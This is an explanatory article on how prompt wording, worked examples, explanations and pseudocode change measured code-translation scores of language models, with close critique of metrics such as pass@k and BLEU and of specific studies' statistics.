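# How Prompt Wording and Format Change Measured Code-Translation Ability in Language Models

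## What a code-translation test measures and what the prompt contributes

Code translation means rewriting a program in another programming language without changing its behaviour. Organisations need it when they move old software to newer languages, and doing it by hand is slow. Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, cite the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which spent around $750 million and five years converting its platform from COBOL. Most automatic tools of that time applied hand-written rewrite rules. Lachaux and colleagues instead trained a neural network, TransCoder, in which a single start symbol selected the output language, so testers had no prompt wording to choose.

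Whoever tests a large language model has to write the prompt, the ordinary text that tells the model what to do. Two people can give the same model the same programs, word the request differently and get different scores. The size and causes of that difference matter to anyone who uses the scores to rank models or judge what a model can do.

### One small program in two translations

Tang, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) show the effect in *Explain-then-Translate*, where they had a model translate a short Python function into R, a language for statistics, with two different prompts. The function returns the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly, so for 15 it returns 5. It counts down from n − 1 and stops at the first number that leaves no remainder.

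The first prompt asked for the R version immediately. The answer is structured correctly but has one wrong loop bound. Python's `range(n)` stops at n − 1, while R's `seq(n)` includes n, and since every number divides itself, the R function returns its own input. The second prompt asked the model to explain the Python program in a couple of sentences before translating it. The explanation described the loop as running from n − 1 down to 1, and the R code that followed correctly starts at n − 1.

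| Version | Loop | Numbers tried for n = 15 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python source | `reversed(range(n))` | 14, 13, … 5 | 5 |
| R, asked for directly | `rev(seq(n))` | 15 | 15 |
| R, after an explanation | `rev(seq_len(n - 1))` | 14, 13, … 5 | 5 |

The software company MacPaw publishes a Swift version of the same problem with five tests, in which the inputs 3, 7, 10, 100 and 49 should give 1, 1, 5, 50 and 7. A function that returns its own input fails all five. One of the Swift solutions on MacPaw's page has the same error, a counter that runs up to and including n.

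Tang and colleagues picked this example to illustrate their method, and chance could have reversed the result for a single pair of answers. Over many programs, they did find that explanations improved translation on average when the prompt contained no worked examples. The example is useful mainly because it is small enough to follow through a whole test.

### From source program to score

A test item begins with a source program and a set of tests, and the evaluator makes decisions in preparing them. Macedo, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format*, started with 4,000 translation tasks, dropped those with source programs longer than 3,072 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and then evened out the number of tasks per language pair, which left 3,820. Tang and colleagues removed their programs' English problem descriptions, so the model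 saw only the code.

The program then goes into a prompt template, a fixed text with a gap for the code. The prompt framing is everything in the template except the program: the instruction, any steps the model should take first, examples, hints and layout. One common hint is the target signature, the first line of the function in the target language. Tang and colleagues supply it, so in the largest-divisor item the model only has to complete the body of an R function whose name and argument are given. Tao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation*, wrote four templates for the same task: a bare request, a request with the target signature, a request with the library imports the solution needs, and a request to translate line by line.

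A template may also include worked examples, each a source program with its finished translation. Prompting without examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot. Tao and colleagues tried zero, one and two examples, and Tang and colleagues tried zero and four. Researchers may choose examples that address a model's known weaknesses. Tang and colleagues had noticed that GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model they mainly tested, translated nested functions badly into Java, which does not allow them. The first of their four examples therefore shows how to move a nested function outside the function that contains it. They chose the last example because it has one long, complicated line, and such lines had been producing bad explanations.

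Sampling also affects the results. A language model writes one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a correct program on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Tang and colleagues generated 20 answers per program at a temperature of 0.2. Tao and colleagues scored only the first answer and used a temperature of 0.01, which makes the output nearly the same every time.

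A model may return only code, or code with a greeting above it and commentary below. Extraction, the step that separates the program from any surrounding text, follows a rule written by the evaluator. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) ends each answer at stop sequences, strings that usually mark the end of a function. One stop sequence for Ruby was an empty line, which Tang and colleagues replaced because it cut off the second half of any translation with an empty line in the middle. Macedo and colleagues show at length that extraction errors like this cause correct programs to fail.

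A script then compiles the program, if the language requires it, and runs it under a time limit. A program can compile and still fail the tests. On the largest-divisor problem, MacPaw reports that 83% of Swift solutions compiled and 43% passed.

The last step is to run the unit tests, each of which gives the function an input and compares the output with the expected value. Cassano and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes all of them, so a "correct" program may still be wrong on inputs the tests don't include. For n = 1, for example, the Python function divides by zero and crashes, while the good R translation above returns 1. None of MacPaw's five tests would reveal this difference.

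Tests can also be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the C++ and Python items in the set Lachaux and colleagues had built for TransCoder had mistakes in the reference programs or unsuitable tests. Some tests, for instance, required exact equality between decimal numbers that two correct programs may round differently. With a direct prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 80.8% from C++ to Python on the original set and 90% on the repaired set.

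The evaluator chooses the prompt and sampling settings, which affect what the model writes, and the extraction rules, time limits and tests, which affect how that output is scored. These choices can interact, since a prompt that asks for an explanation produces more prose for the extraction rule to remove.

### Computational accuracy, pass@k and BLEU

Lachaux and colleagues introduced computational accuracy, the measure that most translation studies now use in some form. It is the share of translated programs that give the same outputs as the source program on the test inputs. A translation counts as a failure if its output is wrong on even one input.

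Because answers vary from draw to draw, evaluators often take several per program and report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests. The usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The evaluator draws n answers for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and counts the number c that pass. Then

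pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of k answers, taken from the n without putting any back, contains only failures. Subtracting it from 1 leaves the chance of at least one success. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose that 3 of 20 R translations of the largest-divisor function pass. For k = 1, the fraction of selections that contain only failures is 17/20, so pass@1 is 0.15, the share of correct answers. For k = 5, there are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 answers, and 6,188 of them contain only failures. That fraction is about 0.40, so pass@5 is about 0.60. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the five attempts as independent draws with a success rate of 0.15 each, because that estimate is biased and too low on average. Here it gives 1 − 0.85⁵,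 or about 0.56.

The same model on the same problem thus scores 0.15 or 0.60 depending on k, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing k. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of k answers. Most users have no such oracle, so pass@1 is closer to what they get. The best temperature also depends on k. For one of the models that Chen and colleagues trained, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, where varied answers help. Tao and colleagues score one answer per program and treat computational accuracy and pass@1 as the same measure. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several languages, still uses the formula.

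Older studies relied on BLEU, which measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a reference text. BLEU was designed for translation between human languages and is computed without running the code, so it can score a wrong translation above a correct one. In the largest-divisor example, the wrong R function differs from the right one in little more than a "− 1", so its overlap with a correct reference would be high. A correct R function that found the smallest factor above 1 and divided n by it would share much less text with the reference and score lower.

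Lachaux and colleagues found that 3.1% of TransCoder's translations from C++ to Java matched the reference exactly, while 60.9% gave the right outputs. The BLEU score was 85.4. They conclude that BLEU does not correlate well with computational accuracy, which slightly overstates their results, since both measures rank the six language directions in the same order. But the differences between directions vary greatly in size across the two measures. From Java-to-Python to Python-to-Java, BLEU drops by 3.5 points and computational accuracy by more than 10. The evidence against BLEU is stronger for single programs. Chen and colleagues compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily. BLEU is therefore of little use for detecting whether a prompt has turned a wrong program into a right one, or the reverse.

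### The main test sets

Two common datasets consist of programs people wrote for contests and practice sites. *CodeNet* (2021) holds about 13.9 million submissions to 4,053 problems, in 55 languages, from the judging sites AIZU and AtCoder. Translation studies use small samples of it. Macedo and colleagues, for example, used 1,000 programs, 200 in each of five languages. *AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) contains 9,515 problems with solutions in Java and Python, but only 250 examples have unit tests.

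The other family descends from HumanEval, the 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, with 7.7 tests per problem on average. HumanEval was meant for writing code from an English description, and each descendant adapts it in its own way:

- MultiPL-E carries the function signatures, descriptions and tests over into 18 further languages by means of small rule-based converters. It leaves out the function bodies. To get a translation test from it, Tang and colleagues put the Python solutions into the prompt and took the descriptions out.
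- HumanEval-X comes from the team behind the code model CodeGeeX, according to *A Survey of Neural Code Intelligence* (2024). It does contain reference solutions in the other languages, which is why *CodeBERTScore* (2023), a study of metrics that need a reference, drew on it.
- PolyHumanEval, by Tao and colleagues, has hand-written solutions to all 164 problems in 14 languages, 2,296 programs in total.

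Most of these are short, self-contained functions, and Tang and colleagues themselves doubt whether they resemble the programs that companies need to translate.

### Three ways of asking

Most of the evidence on prompts comes from comparisons of three procedures. In direct translation, the model is asked to write the target program with no intermediate step. In explain-then-translate, the model first describes the source program, then translates it with the source still in view. Tang and colleagues tested three kinds of description: a summary of a few sentences, a line-by-line account, and a line-by-line account that breaks complicated lines into parts. In translation from a description alone, the source is first turned into a description or pseudocode, and a model then writes the target program from that text without seeing the source.

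*Specification-Driven Code Translation Powered by Large Language Models* (2024) compares prompts that contain only the source code, only a description, or both. Grynets, Piznak and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Code-Text-Code Reengineering for LLM-Mediated Software Evolution*, argue for translating through a description because direct conversion tends to carry over patterns from the old language. They also warn that an ordinary summary may miss details the new program needs. The explanation of the largest-divisor function illustrates this risk. Its first sentence describes a function that returns the largest divisor of n, which, read literally, is n itself. A model given only this sentence could follow it correctly and still write the faulty R version. The bound that excludes n appears in the next sentence and in the source.

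With three procedures in use, the prompt easily becomes a confound, a factor that also affects the score and can be mistaken for the ability being measured. Suppose one laboratory tests its model with a direct prompt, another tests a rival model with explain-then-translate, and the rival scores higher. The rival may be better at translation, or the explanations may have raised its score, and readers can't tell which from the two published scores alone.

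Studies designed to compare prompts have the same difficulty, because it is hard to change only one part of a prompt. In Tang and colleagues' four-shot prompts for Java, the direct version describes the model as a "helpful and faithful compiler", while the explaining version describes it as an AI assistant that knows all programming languages. That opening line could account for part of any difference in score. Tai, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *NL in the Middle*, test a prompt in which the model reasons through a description, and a two-step procedure in which the second step receives only the description. The reasoning prompt includes one worked example and the two-step procedure has none, so a gap between their scores could come from the missing source code or from the missing example.

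## Paired experiments on explaining before translating

A paired experiment gives one model the same programs and tests under two prompts, so a difference in score can't come from the model or the test set. Researchers have used this design since early 2023 to compare translating a program directly with explaining it first. In the most thorough of these comparisons, explanations raised the average score by 5.6 points when the prompt had no worked examples, but left it roughly unchanged when the prompt had four.

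### The first report

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) mainly wanted a model to find and repair errors in its own programs. The model writes a program, explains it, receives the results of any available tests and then writes a corrected version. One task was translating 560 C++ functions from the TransCoder set into Python, with ten tests for each function. In a side experiment, they dropped the repair loop and only had the model explain the C++ function before translating it.

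Both prompts contain the same three worked examples: a function that adds 1 to a number by flipping bits, a factorial, and a sum of products over pairs of numbers. The explaining version adds a line-by-line explanation of the C++ code between each source program and its translation, and its instruction asks for the explanation first. Codex, an OpenAI model for code, scored 80.4% with a single direct answer. Explanations added 2 to 3 percentage points, or 11 to 17 more correct translations out of 560 functions, and the gain held across the different numbers of sampled answers tested.

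One example from the experiments shows how an explanation can help. A C++ function copies a string character by character until it reaches the null character that marks the end. Python strings have no such marker, so a literal translation runs past the last character. Codex made this mistake with the direct prompt. The explanation described the null character as the end of the string, and the Python code that followed also stopped at the last position.

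Tang and colleagues cite this result once as C++ to Python and once as Python to C++. The prompts in Chen, Lin and colleagues' appendix use C++ as the source language. The finding covers one model and one pair of common languages, so Tang and colleagues set out to test it more widely.

### The design of *Explain-then-Translate*

Tang and colleagues' test set, MultiPL-C2C (for "code to code"), contains up to 161 of the HumanEval programs in each of 19 languages. They tested translation from Python into each of the 18 other languages, then between 16 pairs chosen to mix common and rare languages, two of which repeat pairs from the Python series. They count 36 directions in all. Most of the results come from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They also ran three open models: CodeGen2 with 1 billion and 16 billion parameters, and a Code Llama model with 34 billion.

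Each program was translated with four prompts, the direct prompt and one for each of the three kinds of explanation. The short explanations averaged about 1.5 times the length of the source program, and both line-by-line kinds averaged about five times its length.

For the 18 directions out of Python, Tang and colleagues reused the explanations GPT-3.5 had written for translation into Java, after removing the parts about Java with a script. Differences between target languages therefore can't come from better or worse explanations. To check whether reuse affected the scores, they also had the model write a short explanation for each target language. The average score was 67.7% with these and 68.1% with the reused explanations, a difference small enough to be chance.

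Because the explanations were reused, an error in one can spoil the same program in all 18 languages, so the 18 results are not independent confirmations. The 20 answers per program also all followed a single explanation, so they don't show how much the score depends on which explanation the model happened to write. In a later test that gives an idea of this variation, Tang and colleagues generated 20 short explanations per program for Python to Java, with one translation from each, and repeatedly picked one at random. The score averaged 83.0% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so differences of a point or two in a single translation direction are weak evidence.

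The effect of asking for an explanation depended on whether the prompt included the target function's signature. Tang and colleagues repeated the C++-to-Python test on their repaired version of the TransCoder set, using GPT-3.5 and no worked examples. Without the signature, asking for an explanation lowered the score from 90% to 77%. With the signature, the score rose slightly, from 88% to 89.9%. Most of the additional failures without the signature had the wrong number of arguments. For example, one C++ function takes an array and its length and returns the most frequent element. After explaining it, GPT-3.5 wrote a Python function that takes only the array, as a Python programmer normally would. The logic is correct, but the test passes two arguments, so the call fails.

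Chen, Lin and colleagues supplied no signature either and still found a gain. All three of their worked examples keep the original argument list, which may have led Codex to do the same.

### Scores with and without worked examples

The table averages the GPT-3.5 results for translation from Python, weighting each language equally. It groups languages by how much code is available to train on, using the categories that Tang and colleagues took from MultiPL-E.

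| Target languages | Direct, no examples | Short explanation, no examples | Direct, four examples | Short explanation, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript, C++, Java, TypeScript | 79.3 | 83.7 | 85.6 | 83.9 |
| PHP, Ruby, C#, Go | 67.1 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 74.2 |
| Perl, R, Rust, Scala, Swift | 59.5 | 67.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| Bash, Lua, Racket, Julia, D | 48.5 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 60.2 |
| All 18 | 62.5 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.9 |

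Without examples, the short explanation raised the score in 16 of the 18 languages. The largest gains were 11 points for Scala, 10 for Racket and 9.9 for Perl. The two types of line-by-line explanation did about as well on average, at 68.3% and 67.6%.

Tang and colleagues describe the improvement from explaining, when the prompt has no examples, as consistent across all 18 directions, but JavaScript is an exception. The direct prompt scored 85.5% there, and the three explaining prompts scored 84.8%, 84.3% and 83.2%. Explanations written specifically for JavaScript raised the short version to 85.7%, which is still no real gain over the direct prompt. Ruby scored the same with the short explanation as without it, although the line-by-line explanations helped.

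Four worked examples raised the average score for direct translation by 9.3 points, compared with 5.6 points for a short explanation. The Bash score rose from 51.3% to 74.8% with the examples. Adding short explanations to a prompt that already had the examples lowered the average by 0.9 points, as scores rose in eight languages and fell in ten. Line-by-line explanations left the average unchanged at 71.8%, and the more detailed kind raised it to 72.1%.

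Part of the loss came from the explanations in the examples, which seem to have pushed the model towards a fixed style. When Tang and colleagues put the explanations from the no-example runs into the four-example prompts, the average recovered to 71.6%, level with direct translation. They also generated 20 explanations per program and chose one by a simple measure, such as the number of code fragments it quotes. The best variant averaged 72.6%, less than a point above the direct prompt, and needed far more computation.

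The results for C++ to Python are even less favourable. On the MultiPL-C2C programs with four examples, GPT-3.5 scored 93.9% when translating directly and between 89.2% and 89.9% with the three kinds of explanation. Chen, Lin and colleagues had found a gain of 2 to 3 points in this direction with three examples. The two studies used different models and programs, so the cause of the discrepancy is hard to isolate. GPT-3.5 may have had few errors left for an explanation to prevent, since it already scored 93.9% without one.

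The gain also depends on how many attempts are counted. On pass@10, the average without examples rises by 3.6 points, from 71.7% to 75.3%. Tang and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes the answers more alike, so ten attempts that follow the same explanation are less likely to include a lucky success.

Results for the open models are mixed. These are again averages over the 18 languages, without examples:

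| Model | Direct | Short explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5 | 68.1 | +5.6 |
| Code Llama, 34 billion | 43.4 | 47.5 | +4.1 |
| CodeGen2, 16 billion | 26.9 | 26.3 | −0.6 |
| CodeGen2, 1 billion | 4.5 | 7.3 | +2.8 |

The larger CodeGen2 model gained nothing, and Tang and colleagues suspect that it writes poor explanations. The smallest model did somewhat better with explanations written by GPT-3.5, but its success rate still averaged only 8.1%, so it could make only limited use of a good description. Two models tested with the same explaining prompt may therefore gain different amounts from it.

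### How 5.6 points became 12%

*Explain-then-Translate* reports in its abstract an average improvement of 12% without examples. This is a relative gain, the increase divided by the original score, rather than an absolute gain of 12 percentage points, which would be the difference between the two scores.

Absolute and relative gains can diverge widely, as they do for Racket and Scala. Racket rose from 31.3% to 41.3%, an absolute gain of 10 points and a relative gain of 32%. Scala rose from 63.7% to 74.7%, an absolute gain of 11 points but a relative gain of only 17%. Racket therefore counts for almost twice as much as Scala in an average of relative gains, even though Scala gained more correct translations.

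The published figure involves another choice. For each language, Tang and colleagues took whichever of the three kinds of explanation had scored best. The same results can therefore give four different summaries:

| Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Average score with short explanations minus average direct score | 5.6 points |
| The same difference divided by the average direct score | 9.0% |
| Relative gain for each language, then averaged | 10.1% |
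| The same, using the best kind of explanation for each language | 11.5% |

The last figure, rounded up, is the 12% in the abstract. These calculations are all correct, but choosing the best kind of explanation after seeing the scores favours explanation, because the highest of three scores tends to benefit from luck and the direct prompt had only one score per language. Someone picking one kind of explanation in advance could expect a gain of about 5 to 6 points on this test.

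Chen, Lin and colleagues also report a 12% improvement in translation, but they mean percentage points. Their full repair procedure, with access to the tests, took Codex from 80.4% to 92.5%. Explaining the source added about half as many points, though a reader comparing the two abstracts could easily conclude that it helps as much as repairing failed programs with test results.

### Common and rare languages

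Tang and colleagues report that explanations help more when the target language is rare. The relative gain is 6.2% for the most common group of targets and 14.5% for the rarest. Much of that difference arises because the rarest group's gain is divided by a lower starting score. In points, the gains are 4.8 and 6.4, and with short explanations alone the largest gain is in a different group, which contains Perl, R, Rust, Scala and Swift.

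They also conclude that common target languages benefit from detailed explanations and rare ones from short explanations, but the averages support this only weakly. For the four most common targets, the short explanation scored highest overall because it did much better than the detailed kind in C++. For the five rarest, it beat the ordinary line-by-line explanation by just 0.1 points and the most detailed kind by 1.5.

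The 16 mixed pairs show what happens when the source language is rare too. Each row below averages four pairs, without worked examples.

| Source and target | Direct | Short explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common to common | 83.0 | 83.3 | +0.3 |
| Common to very rare | 50.4 | 58.0 | +7.6 |
| Very rare to common | 81.7 | 82.0 | +0.3 |
| Very rare to very rare | 50.7 | 55.6 | +4.9 |

Tang and colleagues attribute the weak gains in translating from rare to common languages to poor explanations, since a model that has seen little Racket or D may misdescribe a program written in it. But the short explanation helped just as little between two common languages, where that reason doesn't apply, so the target language seems to matter more than the source. The results for detailed explanations fit their account better. The most detailed kind raised the average by 1.5 points between common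 languages and lowered it by about the same amount from rare to common ones, as one would expect if longer descriptions of unfamiliar code contain more mistakes.

Each row covers only four language pairs, so individual results have a large effect. The short explanation raised the score by 11.2 points from Racket to Java but lowered it by 7 from D to C++. The set of programs also varied by source language, because not every program had a correct version in each one. The D tests used 116 programs and the Python tests up to 161. If the missing programs were harder than average, the direct scores from D would be inflated.

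### Hard and easy programs

Tang and colleagues sorted the programs by difficulty to see whether the average gain hid programs that got worse. They measured difficulty as the share of a program's 20 direct translations that passed. Programs with low direct pass rates mostly improved with an explanation, while those with high rates often did worse. They suggest that explaining an easy program may add redundant or inconsistent information that confuses the model.

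Their way of sorting exaggerates this pattern. It relies on the pass rate over 20 direct answers, which is partly luck. Some programs look hard because those answers happened to go badly, and others look easy because they happened to go well. A new set of direct answers would on average score higher on the first group and lower on the second, an effect called regression to the mean. The explained answers were a new set, so "hard" programs would seem to gain and "easy" ones to lose even if explanations had no effect.

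Limits at both ends of the scale add to the effect. A program that failed all 20 direct attempts can't do worse with an explanation, and one that passed all 20 can't do better. Because Tang and colleagues left programs with equal scores out of their chart, any charted program that failed every direct attempt must have improved with an explanation, and any that passed every direct attempt must have got worse.

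The same problem affects a rule they tried for deciding when to explain. If fewer than 90% of a program's direct answers passed, they used its explained score; otherwise, they used its direct score. The rule scored higher than both always explaining and never explaining in 35 of 36 directions, usually by about 1 point over the better of the two.

Such a rule can raise the score even if explanations don't help. For example, if a program's translations pass 90% of the time under either prompt, at least 18 of its 20 direct answers will pass in about 68% of cases, and the rule keeps that score. In the remaining cases, fewer pass by chance, and the rule replaces the direct answers with explained ones that average 90%. The expected score is therefore 92.6%, although neither prompt averages more than 90%. Programs that always pass or always fail gain nothing, so the inflation over a whole test set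 is smaller, but it could still account for a good part of a 1-point advantage. Tang and colleagues call the rule impractical because it requires testing the direct translations first.

Some of the pattern must be real, because the average rose by 5.6 points and programs that already passed nearly every time had almost no room to improve. The gains therefore came from programs that the direct prompt often got wrong. The claim that explanations harm easy programs is less certain. The existing data could test it by using ten of the 20 direct answers to set the difficulty and the other ten as the comparison.

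Another remedy is to measure difficulty by something other than the model's own answers. Tang and colleagues partly did this by grouping programs by length. Explanations helped about equally at all lengths, though somewhat more for the longest programs when the target language was common. If length is a fair stand-in for difficulty, the advantage for hard programs is much weaker than it appears when programs are sorted by pass rate.

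*Can Emulating Semantic Translation Help LLMs with Code Translation?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,690 translation tasks made from 323 LeetCode problems in six languages. LeetCode, a programming practice site, labels its problems easy, medium or hard. The models wrote pseudocode, an informal outline of the program's steps, instead of a prose explanation. Combining direct and pseudocode-based translations, and using tests to choose among them, improved accuracy over direct translation alone by 4.10% on easy problems, 7.44% on medium ones and 13.76% on hard ones.

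Luck in the models' answers didn't affect these labels, so regression to the mean can't explain the increase. But hard problems leave more room for improvement, and the figures describe a combination of two methods chosen with the help of tests. The figures make it more plausible that an intermediate description helps most on hard programs, but they don't show how much an explanation would add in a single attempt.

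### Whether the result still holds

Tang and colleagues published their study in December 2023. Besides their doubts about such short functions, they did not know whether the findings would extend to stronger models such as GPT-4. They were also disappointed by the results with worked examples. Because a few examples are easy to obtain for most language pairs, they conceded that explanations "may not actually be useful for many applications of interest".

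Later studies changed the design too much for a direct comparison. Chen, Xu and colleagues gave each model ten attempts per task, and in some of their procedures the model does not see the source program at the second step. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) and Tai and colleagues also include a method that translates from a description alone. None of these studies uses a recent model to repeat the test of a short explanation with and without worked examples.

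*Neural Code Translation of Legacy Code* (2026) tests newer models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Opus and Gemma 4) on translation from APL, an old language written in special symbols, into C#. Adding natural-language descriptions to the prompt raised every model's pass rate. APL is very rare and C# is fairly common, a combination in which GPT-3.5 had gained little on average. Newer models may describe rare languages better, or APL may be so compact that any description supplies missing information. Target signatures produced a substantial improvement here as well. The highest score, 79.59%, came from a procedure that also let the model correct its program using the results of running it, so it doesn't measure the effect of the descriptions alone.

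*Revisiting the Role of Natural Language Code Comments in Code Translation* (2026) puts the explanation in comments inside the source program, and a model other than the translator may write them. In one example, Granite, a family of models from IBM, translated a short Python program that reads a list of numbers and prints the position of the only odd or only even one. The resulting Java compiled but failed some tests. After a GPT model added comments to the Python code, Granite's translation passed all the tests, and it still did with only three of the comments. This is a single case, like the largest-divisor example.

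The 2023 comparison would also be harder to define today, because many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, whether or not the prompt requests it. A direct prompt may already produce something like an explanation, so explicitly asking for one would add less.

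## Keeping the source in view or replacing it with a description

Tang and colleagues kept the source program in the prompt while the model wrote its translation, so an explanation could only add to the information available. A model translating from a description alone has only what the description includes. Both procedures ask a model to explain first, but in most comparisons adding an explanation to the source raises the score or leaves it about level, while replacing the source with a description lowers it, sometimes by more than half.

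### Ten prompts for one model

Tai and colleagues tested both procedures on the same 1,000 CodeNet programs. Each program was in C, C++, Go, Java or Python and had to be translated into the other four languages, which gives 4,000 translations per prompt. Besides descriptions in English, they tried syntax trees, which are outlines of a program's grammatical structure. These are the results for six of their ten prompts:

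| Prompt | Source in view | Worked examples | Correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | 0 | 28.6% |
| Direct | Yes | 1 | 33.5% |
| Description, then translation | Yes | 1 | 42.4% |
| Syntax tree, then translation | Yes | 1 | 32.2% |
| Description alone | No | 0 | 10.7% |
| Syntax tree alone | No | 0 | 2.6% |

Describing the program raised the score by 8.9 points, from 33.5% to 42.4%, when both prompts contained the same worked example. Tai and colleagues report a gain of 13.8 points, and *Intermediate Representations for Improved Code Translation with LLMs*, a conference abstract of the same study, repeats that figure. The reported gain is larger because the comparison is with a direct prompt that had no example and scored 28.6%. Adding the example to the direct prompt accounts for the other 4.9 points.

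Even the 8.9 points may not all come from the description, because the instructions also differ. The one-example direct prompt forbids explanations and commentary. The describing prompt does not, and its example begins with a two-sentence comment about what the program does. If the model tends to write helpful notes when allowed, the ban may have lowered the direct prompt's score.

The two-step prompts had no worked example, so their baseline is 28.6%. Replacing the source with a description lowered the score by 17.9 points. The first-step prompt was only a request to summarize the code and did not mention types, input format or special cases.

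Missing information is only part of the problem. A complete syntax tree contains nearly everything in the program, yet translation from the tree alone almost always failed. The model had to write the tree itself, so a mistake anywhere in that long, unfamiliar notation would carry over into the translation, where the model could also make new mistakes.

The main model in this study is Open Gpt4 8X7B, which Tai and colleagues describe as an open-source version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Open_Gpt4_8x7B_v0.1*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, rombodawg describes it as a merger of community models built on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. On the page for the second version, rombodawg hopes the model might compete with GPT-4 and asks users whether it deserves its name. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 82.0% on the same CodeNet sample in an earlier study. Open Gpt4 8X7B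 and GPT-4 are different models, but Tai and colleagues attribute the gap between the models' scores to updates to GPT-4 and random variation.

The confusion extends to the model's size. Tai and colleagues say it has 7 billion parameters and conclude that a better prompt let it beat StarCoder, a code model with 15.5 billion. The second version has 46.7 billion, the same as Mixtral, so the supposedly smaller model is about three times as large as StarCoder.

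The describing prompt also did not help every model. StarCoder improved only from 36.3% to 38.0%, and CodeGen, another code model, fell from 18.4% to 4.9%. Neither was tested with the one-example direct prompt, so the example, rather than the description, could have caused the weak results. In the published prompt, the example comes after the program to be translated, so the text ends with a finished C program and the words "End of Code". A model trained mainly to continue text could treat that as the end of the task.

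The same baseline is missing for AVATAR, where Open Gpt4 8X7B rose from 17.6% to 24.3%. Some of that gain probably also comes from the example.

### Pseudocode with and without the source

Chen, Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of including the source code more cleanly. Their models first wrote pseudocode for each program, then translated it from either the pseudocode alone or the pseudocode and the source together. Both prompts supplied the target signature but no worked examples, and their instructions differed only in a passage telling the model how to use the source.

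Of the 323 LeetCode problems, 116 are easy, 160 medium and 47 hard. The five models were two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, Phi-4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Each had ten attempts at a task, so the scores are pass@10. These are the averages over the five models:

| Ten attempts with | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 92.1% | 82.9% | 62.0% |
| Pseudocode alone | 86.3% | 73.9% | 51.9% |
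| Pseudocode and source | 92.7% | 83.6% | 63.7% |
| Five direct, five from pseudocode alone | 95.8% | 88.7% | 69.5% |
| Five direct, five from pseudocode and source | 95.9% | 89.1% | 70.5% |

Restoring the source code to the pseudocode prompt added 6.4 points on easy tasks, 9.7 on medium ones and 11.8 on hard ones. But pseudocode with the source gained less than 2 points over direct translation at any difficulty level, so most of the improvement came from recovering what was lost when the source was removed.

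Replacing the source with pseudocode lowered some models' scores much more than others'. On hard tasks, the larger Qwen model dropped from 70.6% with direct translation to 67.7% with pseudocode alone, while the smaller one dropped from 54.0% to 32.9%. Each model wrote its own pseudocode, so a weaker model had to translate from a poorer description.

The models may have seen solutions to older problems during training, which could have distorted these results, so Chen, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 114 problems published after the models' training data ended. The order stayed the same, with pseudocode alone at 71.6%, direct translation at 80.8%, pseudocode with the source at 81.6% and the mix that included the source at 86.8%.

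### When losing detail helps

One short C++ function in the study takes a number n and returns the smallest number greater than or equal to n whose binary form is all ones. It counts the binary digits in n by taking the base-2 logarithm, adding 1, and storing the result as a whole number, which in C++ drops the fraction. It then returns the number whose binary form is that many ones.

In direct translation to Rust, the larger Qwen model kept the logarithm but rounded it up instead of adding 1. The two calculations agree for most numbers but differ when n is a power of two. The logarithm of 4 is exactly 2, so rounding up leaves it at 2, and the Rust program finds two digits instead of three.

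| n | n in binary | C++ source | Rust, direct | Rust, from pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 101 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 1000 | 15 | 7 | 15 |

The model's pseudocode computed the number of bits needed to represent n, and then a number with that many bits set to 1, without mentioning a logarithm. From this, the model used a Rust function to count the zeros at the front of a 32-bit number and subtracted that count from 32, which is correct for every row in the table. All five models made a similar mistake in direct translation, and four succeeded with their own pseudocode.

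The description helped here because it left out a detail that the model would otherwise have copied badly. In another example, a Python line replaces a whole list at once, setting each element to the smaller of itself and its left neighbour. DeepSeek-Coder's direct Java translation changed the array one element at a time, so later elements were compared with neighbours that had already changed. The model's pseudocode specified "a new array", and the Java program written from that pseudocode used one.

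These cases fit the argument of Grynets and colleagues that direct conversion tends to carry over patterns from the source language. They also fit the differences between language pairs, since mixing in pseudocode attempts generally helped most when the target was a strict language such as Rust or Go. For the larger Qwen model on medium tasks, the relative gain was 13.6% from Python to Rust and 5.5% from Rust to Python.

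### What a description loses

The same process can remove details the program needs. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that pseudocode often omits data types, which matters when a calculation depends on precision. Pseudocode may name a complicated algorithm without giving its steps, in which case the model writes the standard version and loses any changes the programmer made. It can also make loop bounds ambiguous, whereas a C++ or Java loop states them exactly. A loop "from 1 to n" may or may not include n, the same ambiguity that caused the error in the largest-divisor function.

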